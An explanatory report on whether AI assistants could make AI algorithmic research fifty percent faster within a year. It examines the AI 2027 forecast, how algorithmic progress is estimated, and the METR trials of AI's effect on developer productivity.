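# Whether AI Can Make AI Research Fifty Percent Faster Within a Year: The Evidence from Software Productivity

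## What a fifty percent speed-up of AI research means

Companies that build AI models use them to help build the next ones. Researchers at these companies spend much of their day writing code for experiments, debugging it, monitoring runs and interpreting the results. AI assistants can now do much of this work. If they save enough time, the methods for training AI may improve faster, and the next generation of assistants may save even more time. Forecasters disagree about the size of this speed-up, which one much-discussed forecast put at fifty percent by early 2026.

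That forecast comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. In early 2026, OpenBrain's staff work with an in-house model, Agent-1, and are "making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". Agent-1 knows practically every programming language, solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, and matches top experts given eight hours on well-defined research-engineering tasks. But it is bad at simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it has not played before, and *AI 2027* likens it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. The claim therefore concerns a fast but uneven programmer that works under human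 direction and is far from doing research by itself.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave the same figure of 1.5 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. The scenario's overall pace was somewhat faster than the team itself expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an accompanying post by one member, compares it to an 80th-percentile fast case. But the fifty percent speed-up falls in the period up to the end of 2026, which the team considered much better grounded than what followed because its forecasts for that period mostly extended existing trends.

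### Algorithms, compute and the multiplier

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 of them, by the scenario's estimate. A developer can get a more capable model by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means getting more out of the same compute. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its algorithms have improved 3x in a year.

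The name is a little misleading, because better training data may explain more of the saving than better algorithms do. For that reason Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calls it "software progress".

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. In an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, a newer model uses twice the compute of an older one and its algorithms need only half the compute for the same performance, so effective compute has grown fourfold.

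The progress multiplier is the rate of algorithmic progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. At 1.5, one week with AI brings as much progress as a week and a half without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the measure all-inclusive, so it also counts the hours a team spends waiting for an experiment to finish.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion paper, states the comparison more exactly, using two imagined versions of the leading laboratory. Neither may add a significant amount of computing power. One uses AI as normal, while the other may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic work. The restricted laboratory may still use AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a static role, such as the subject of an experiment or a source of synthetic training data, because they want the multiplier to measure only help with the kind of work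 that human researchers do.

No such restricted laboratory exists, so every figure for the multiplier depends on an estimate of how fast a company would have moved under the restriction. Two people who agree on every fact about the real company can therefore still disagree about the multiplier.

### A worked example

A fifty percent speed-up means that twelve months of research produce the progress that would otherwise take eighteen. If algorithms improve 3x a year without AI assistance, the speed-up raises the yearly improvement to 3^1.5, or about 5.2x, because progress compounds. The old 3x gain then takes eight months. The 3x rate is an assumption, and estimates of the real rate vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x.

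Going from 3x to 5.2x a year is a fifty percent speed-up because the speed of a compounding quantity is the growth of its logarithm. The factor itself rises by more than fifty percent. The difference between the two measures is larger when training compute is included. If a company also increases its training compute 4.5x a year, its effective compute grows 13.5x a year without AI help and about 23.4x with it. In log terms that is only about 21% faster, so the company makes its usual year of total progress in a little under ten months.

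"AI 2027" makes the same correction in rounder numbers. It attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so a 50% gain on the algorithmic half speeds up the whole by about 25%. Later in the story, when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, the scenario puts the total speed-up at about 5x, because compute still grows at its normal pace. Reading "50% faster algorithmic progress" as 50% faster AI progress overall roughly doubles the claim.

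The arithmetic also holds only for a limited time. A multiplier compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, and the pace without it may be falling as the easier improvements run out. Researchers assisted by AI reach the same diminishing returns sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an extreme example. If the cost of training a GPT-4-class model had been halving every year and the multiplier suddenly jumped to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit a plateau.

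The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the team's earlier calculations, reports that the old timelines model wrongly let a lasting 2x speed-up double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. The team had not noticed this assumption. The error is probably small for a single year at a 1.5x speed-up, but no one should extend a rate of 5.2x a year for a decade.

### A level or a rise

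"Fifty percent faster within a year" can mean two things. One is that, within a year, AI progress will be 1.5 times as fast as it would be without any AI help, which is what *AI 2027* claims. The other is that progress a year from now will be 1.5 times as fast as it is today.

These differ because today's laboratories already have AI help. If the multiplier is now 1.1 and rises to 1.5, the pace of algorithmic progress goes up by 36%, other things being equal. A 50% rise would require a multiplier of 1.65. The starting point is also uncertain. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario, lists the speed-ups that the forecasters assumed for the time when they were writing, which range from 1.03x to 1.3x. Reaching 1.5 would mean a rise of 46% from the bottom of that range but only 15% from the top.

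METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey that included a forecast about a rise. They asked about a "3X acceleration", meaning a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did over the six years from 2018 to 2024. The baseline is the historical record, so the question requires no comparison with an imaginary laboratory. But acceleration from any cause counts, including a burst of spending on chips.

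Evidence about one meaning can mislead about the other. Algorithms might improve faster because companies hired more researchers, without any help from AI. Or the multiplier might rise to 1.5 while the observed pace stays flat, because new improvements have become harder to find and AI is only making up the difference. A flat trend would then refute the claim that the pace has risen, but not the claim that research is fifty percent faster than it would be without AI.

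### From faster coding to faster progress

People who use AI to program often report speed-ups far above 1.5, but these figures measure coding uplift rather than the progress multiplier. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the programming part of the work. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's whole output, with computing power held fixed. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up a whole laboratory's progress on algorithms. Researcher uplift is usually smaller than coding uplift, and the progress multiplier is usually smaller still.

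The standard tool for the shrinkage from coding to research is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Let p be the share of the work that gets faster and s the factor by which it gets faster. The total gain is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term (1 − p) is the share of work that takes as long as before, and p/s is the time the accelerated share still takes. If coding is half the work, a coding uplift of 2 gives a total speed-up of 1.33x, and an uplift of 8 gives 1.78x. Even if coding were instant, the total would be only 2x, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If coding is a third of the work or less, no finite coding uplift can bring the total to 1.5x.

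When AI makes code quicker to produce, researchers may use more of it per idea, by testing more variants or building better tools. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for this change in the mix of work, but the Cobb-Douglas function does. METR (2026) applies this formula from economics in a note on researcher uplift. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M, coding takes up a share β of the time, and nothing else improves, output is multiplied by M^β. With eight times the code and a share of one half, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83x, compared with 1.78x under Amdahl's law. The note presents the one-half share as uncertain; it is roughly the median of the values that people consulted for the note found reasonable.

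The two formulas make quite different demands on AI assistants for a gain of 1.5x from coding alone:

| Coding's share of the work | Largest possible gain, Amdahl | Coding uplift for 1.5x, Amdahl | Coding uplift for 1.5x, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4x | out of reach | 3.9x |
| 40% | 1.7x | 6x | 2.8x |
| 50% | 2x | 3x | 2.3x |
| 60% | 2.5x | 2.3x | 2.0x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland lean towards the more generous view. They estimate that a future system that made coding about 100 times as fast would make overall progress about 5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, this would require coding to make up about four-fifths of the work, but they reach their estimate differently. A laboratory normally spreads its chips over several projects, because any one team spends so long writing code that it would leave most of the chips idle. With near-instant code, the laboratory could give all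 its chips to the most valuable project for a while, which they think would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add smaller gains from running cheaper experiments, catching bugs before they ruin a run, and testing more variables at once, then lower the estimate to account for the blind spots that identical copies of one AI would share. The product is 5.8x, which they round down to 5x and call a guess.

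Critics usually object that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that time is the wrong measure, because an AI with superhuman judgment about which experiments are worth running could more than double the rate of progress without reducing the time spent running them. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* replies that AI research consists of many different activities, that a gain in one cannot always make up for a delay in another, and that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. In the comments, its author conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones, which covered far more of the work than he had assumed.

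The concession supports the forecast for later years, when the imagined AIs can do nearly everything a researcher does, but it does little to support the fifty percent figure. Agent-1 is mainly a coder, and Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that present systems help more with running experiments than with choosing them. Amdahl's law is a fair first approximation for such an assistant, and a multiplier of 1.5 requires either that coding make up a large share of the work or that researchers find new uses for code that is quick to produce.

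Researcher uplift can in turn produce a smaller gain in algorithmic progress. When all researchers speed up at once, they compete for the same chips and pursue the same promising ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a laboratory whose entire staff worked 30 times as fast would progress only about 7 times as fast, because it would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. The AI Futures Project's newer model therefore treats coding separately from the supply of experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory spends trying out ideas. It also separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an economic model of AI that improves itself, also assumes that software progress needs both thinking and compute for experiments.

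Even a large coding uplift is therefore only the start of a case for a fifty percent speed-up. The assistants have to make programmers faster at real work in an AI company's large, untidy codebases. The time saved has to turn into more research, which means more experiments that someone has thought through and understood, and those experiments have to fit on a limited supply of chips. Enough of them must then lead to better algorithms to outpace the growing difficulty of finding any. For the speed-up to keep growing after that, the better algorithms must produce assistants that help noticeably more than earlier ones did.

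## How fast AI algorithms improve, and how well this is measured

Recognising a fifty percent speed-up requires some knowledge of the usual rate of progress, and nobody knows that rate well. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6x to 20x a year. Researchers have obtained most of that range by analysing a single dataset in different ways.

Almost all the estimates rest on models that companies have already released. For each model, a researcher needs to know its capability, training compute and release date. The release date is easy to find, but companies often keep the training compute secret, and few capability tests stay useful for long because new models soon score close to full marks.

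### Following a fixed level of capability

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year.

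The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy level used to measure it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried several levels for image classifiers. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about a 3x improvement a year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, or roughly 250,000x a year, which cannot be a real rate of progress. Only the newest models of the time could reach 88%, so there was very little history from which to estimate a trend.

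Language models raise the same problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They divided the scale into narrow bands, found the models in each band that used less training compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The ten bands, with 6 to 12 models each, gave rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They consider this approach quite unreliable, partly because small gaps between release dates can produce extreme rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the yearly rate would be 5^12, or about 244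 million times.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also distorts measurements of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, but its training relied on BERT's outputs. Counting only the small model's compute makes this look like a huge algorithmic advance.

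### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses all the models at once. It assumes a formula that links compute, capability and time, and finds the rate of progress that fits the data best. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of this kind. In simplified form, their formula is

L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

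Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. A, B, α and β are constants. The two exponentials represent algorithmic progress, which makes each parameter and each word of text more effective every year. Compute is proportional to N times D, so a + d is the growth rate of algorithmic progress.

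"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted its formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, after comparing about 90 versions. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. A later calculation on updated data, which Epoch AI cites, widened that interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

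The separate effects of compute and algorithms are hard to estimate because the two improved together over the whole period. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a second problem. The formula assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms on the same date, but some are ahead, and a laboratory decides how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes part of the methods' effect to the data, and its estimate of progress is too low. If good methods let a laboratory use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulation, where true progress was 45% a year, the formula estimated 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

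Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at about 0.04. The estimated growth rate has β in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. This correction applies to the logarithm of the yearly multiplier, so if the whole estimate were off by that much, 3x a year would shrink to about 1.13x. Whitfill cautions that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

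The Rosetta Stone paper uses a shorter formula:

C = k·log F + b

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated k, the capability a model gains when the natural log of its training compute rises by one, from three families of Llama models. Meta trained each family in several sizes with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b, the quality of algorithms and data, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

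The formula divides by k and then exponentiates, so a small error in k becomes a large error in the estimated rate of improvement. Estimates from essentially the same data therefore vary widely. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from families, gives 2.7x. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20x.

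### The estimates side by side

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year using a different measure of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. They plotted time horizon against training compute within two families of open models, used the slope to estimate how much of the historical rise in time horizons compute can account for, and attributed the rest to algorithms. They had 30 data points and also relied on a theory in which experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so faster programmers would make no difference.

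Epoch AI's best guess of 10x is the personal estimate of Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher and first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers. He gave it in a February 2026 newsletter and suggested it could easily change. The estimate is higher than most published ones partly because it covers post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. There is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend.

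| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95%, as Epoch AI lists it) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) | Judgement, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

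The rows of the table measure different capabilities over different periods, and the last row includes a stage of training that the first leaves out. The rise down the table is therefore not evidence that progress sped up between 2024 and 2026. Similar figures don't necessarily confirm each other either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3x to 4x a year and points out that one concerns the cost of running models, while the other two concern the cost of training them.

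Still, the methods are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and one simple comparison supports the rough size of their estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho cites an estimate from this case of 2x to 5x a year. It is reasonable to say that algorithms improve severalfold a year, but any more precise figure would be a guess.

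### Gains that grow with scale

At 10x a year, six years of progress would make training a million times as efficient. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but as Anson Ho points out, their algorithms do not look a million times different. The 2024 paper's trend similarly implied a total gain of about 22,000x in roughly a decade, but no pair of models in its dataset showed a gain of even 10,000x.

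In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains. They trained small Transformers, the network design from 2017 that most language models now use, and undid individual improvements to see how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced the compute needed by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for techniques they did not test, the total at this scale stayed below 100x.

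They then varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted the best results at each level of compute C to

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the minimum error, which no model can remove because language is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the remaining error falls as compute grows, and was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To get within 3.4 of that minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to get within 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. (An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI quotes, gave ratios of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.) With the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

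A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. So the refinements save roughly the same share of compute at any model size, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saves more as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found one more change of the second kind by calculation. A 2020 paper had advised laboratories to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. At large scales, a laboratory that follows the old advice wastes more compute the more it has. The calculation assumes that developers followed the old advice, but for many models nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they did.

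The paper extends these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for training budgets in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over LSTMs is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352x and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x, which together make up 88% of the gain on a log scale. The curves in the earlier version of the paper gave a gain of more than 20,000x at 10^23 operations.

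The totals are extrapolated from experiments that end around five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, so a small error in the exponents changes them greatly. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The claim that two changes dominate is more robust than the totals, because it held in all the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried. But it covers methods up to 2023 and leaves out post-training.

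If the claim is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose that companies stopped inventing new algorithms and only trained ever larger versions of one modern design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still grow by about 63% a year, because its advantage increases with scale, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x.

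AI assistants can help researchers find new methods, but they don't increase the part of measured progress that comes from using old methods on more chips. If half of the yearly gain, in log terms, comes from those extra chips, finding new methods 50% faster would raise the measured rate of progress by only 25%. Applying the 50% speedup to an entire 10x yearly gain may therefore overstate the effect of faster research.

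### Better data

Scale is not the whole explanation. Anson Ho observes that capabilities kept rising in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the fullest case that better data explains most algorithmic progress. Early language models learned from almost unfiltered web pages. Newer ones learn from text that companies have filtered, bought from experts or generated with other models, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs vastly better than Llama 2 even though their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. The revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, also support the argument, at around $1 billion each.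 Millidge admits that the argument rests more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They trained models using combinations of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Making both changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the six years. Here too, the combined saving was smaller than the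 product of the separate savings, which would be a factor of 44.

The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but the result is much less certain for large ones, as Patel and Han acknowledge. A small model has little capacity and benefits a great deal from careful data selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also help only at scale, by keeping long training runs from failing, and a test at 10^19 operations does not measure that benefit. The 1.57x is therefore probably too low for leading laboratories. It also leaves out synthetic data, expert-written data and all of post-training.

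A large role for data could make an AI speed-up either more or less likely. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the data. On the other hand, Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the past work on data consisted of trying a filter, training a model and checking the score. An automated researcher could do a lot of that, though it would still need compute for every trial.

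### Why a fifty percent change is hard to detect

Anson Ho's best guess is that AI algorithms improve 10x a year. A fifty percent speed-up would raise that to 10^1.5, or about 32x, a year. His interval for the present rate runs from 2x to 50x, so the true rate could already be 32x. In log terms, the top of the interval is 5.6 times as fast as the bottom, which is a much larger difference than the factor of 1.5 that would have to be detected.

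That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a constant error cancels out when a researcher compares two periods using the same method. In the Rosetta Stone formula, a wrong value of k distorts the log rate before and after a speed-up in the same proportion. The noise in b remains, however, and it is large. Measured against the first Llama family, b rose by 0.30 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. A rate fifty percent faster would be 0.45 a year, which is still inside the interval. That estimate also draws on several years of models, whereas a test of the claim might have only one year of them.

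A 50% speedup lasting one year would also be hard to detect. If algorithms normally improve 10x a year, the speedup would raise that to about 32x, and models at the end of the year would need about a third of the compute they would otherwise have needed. If the normal rate is 3x, they would need a little under three fifths. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, differed in compute by a larger factor than in either case.

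Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for a break in the trend by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and comparing the rates before and after. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference, and they warn that their data are too sparse to rule out weaker changes.

Ho and colleagues (2025) tested their capability scale on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, they could detect the doubling within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Speeding up algorithmic progress by half would also be a much smaller change than a doubling. The leading models gain 0.55 units a year on this scale, of which algorithms contribute about 0.3, so the speedup would raise the total to about 0.70, an increase of 27%.

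Experiments would avoid many of these problems, because a laboratory can hold compute fixed and change only the recipe. The leading companies have the old recipes, the data and the compute figures that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside those companies as one of the biggest unknowns that new data could settle.

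## How much faster AI makes programmers

A fifty percent change in algorithmic progress is hard to detect from outside, so much of the argument is about the first step, AI's effect on programming. This looks easier to measure, because a researcher can let programmers use AI for some tasks and not for others, then compare the times. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower. When it tried again later that year, many programmers did not want to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Most newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them, and the typical answers range from 1.4x in one survey to about 12x in another.

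### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

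Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. On the 136 tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the leading models.

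The main strength of the design is that the developers had to describe each task before the coin flip. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes and found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can write longer code for the same purpose, and a programmer can split one change into three, so these counts can rise when useful work does not. Other trials gave everyone the same artificial task. One found a 56% speed-up for writing a very basic web server, which resembles many examples in a language model's training data.

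Becker and colleagues measured the change in average time:

S = (time with AI allowed) / (time without AI) − 1

They found S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. This means tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, so the developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions, and the main estimate corrects for that.

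The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists, who predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%.

The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25x as fast. They actually worked at 0.84x their speed without AI, so they overestimated their speed with it by a factor of about 1.5. *AI 2027* claims a speed-up of the same size for AI research. If someone reports a 1.5x gain and overestimates by the same factor, AI has not made them faster.

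The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations between predicted and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it does not fully explain why. One possible explanation is that people mistake ease for speed, since some developers said that working with AI took less effort.

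Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it did not help, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. The sample is too small to say how much each cause contributed.

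Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The result also held under other methods of estimating the effect and of handling unfinished tasks.

It is much less clear how far the result applies to AI companies. Their researchers also know their own code well, and much of it is large and old enough to resemble the projects in the trial. But they also write many small programs from scratch to test ideas, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with substantial speed-ups on small new projects. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that AI working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation the projects required. A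 program written for a quick experiment may not need either. The trial is good evidence that programmers' impressions are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, even in early 2025.

### Why the second trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. In February, METR (2026) published the results from more than 800 tasks and warned that they were unreliable.

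| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Neither of the later results rules out a slowdown. At the favourable ends of the intervals, the returning developers would have worked about 1.6 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.2 times as fast.

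METR's study missed some of the most enthusiastic AI users because a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept more developers away. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

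A trial can miss a large speedup if developers leave out a few of the jobs that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 2.8x. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no speedup.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

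METR concludes that the estimates are probably too low and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the study, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI, and staff at AI companies are presumably more like them than like the average volunteer.

Adding the whole missing gain back would still be wrong, because a developer without AI might never have done the two 20-hour jobs in the example. If the jobs were not worth 40 hours of work, the developer has not really gained the 36 hours that AI saved on them.

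### Faster work and more valuable work

When AI makes some tasks much faster, people do more of them. The speed gain, which is how much faster someone completes a fixed set of tasks, then differs from the value gain, which is how much more valuable the person's total work becomes. This problem affects nearly every measurement of AI's effect on programmers.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, with AI, spends four of them building an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken 40 hours, so her week's output would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours without AI. By that measure, she is 1.9 times as fast. But without AI, she would have skipped the dashboard and spent the four hours on her usual work. If the dashboard is worth as much as five hours of that work, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 hours' worth to 41, or by 2.5%.

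A note by METR (2026) calls such projects "Cadillac tasks", and separates three measures of the gain from AI. Let t be the time each task takes without AI and t′ the time it takes with AI. The first measure uses the old tasks, the ones a person would do in a normal day without AI:

gain on old tasks = (sum of t over old tasks) / (sum of t′ over old tasks)

The second uses the same formula for the new tasks, the ones the person chooses once AI is available. The third is the gain in value. Under some simplifying assumptions,

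gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The speedup on old tasks understates the overall gain because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks overstates it because it counts all the time it would take to do by hand things that nobody would have done by hand. Economists apply the same reasoning to price indices. When the price of one good collapses and people buy a lot more of it, valuing their new purchases at the old prices exaggerates how much better off they are.

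METR illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so each is worth little without the other. AI speeds up only the coding. The first two rows of the table are METR's cases, and the last two apply the same formulas to larger speed-ups.

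| Speed-up on code | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 7x | 1.75x | 2.65x | 4x |
| 23x | 1.92x | 4.80x | 12x |

The old-task column uses Amdahl's law with coding as half the work, and the value column uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with the same share. The three measures nearly agree when the speed-up is modest but differ widely when it is large. An engineer in the last row who was asked "how much faster are you with AI?" could truthfully say 2x, 5x or 12x.

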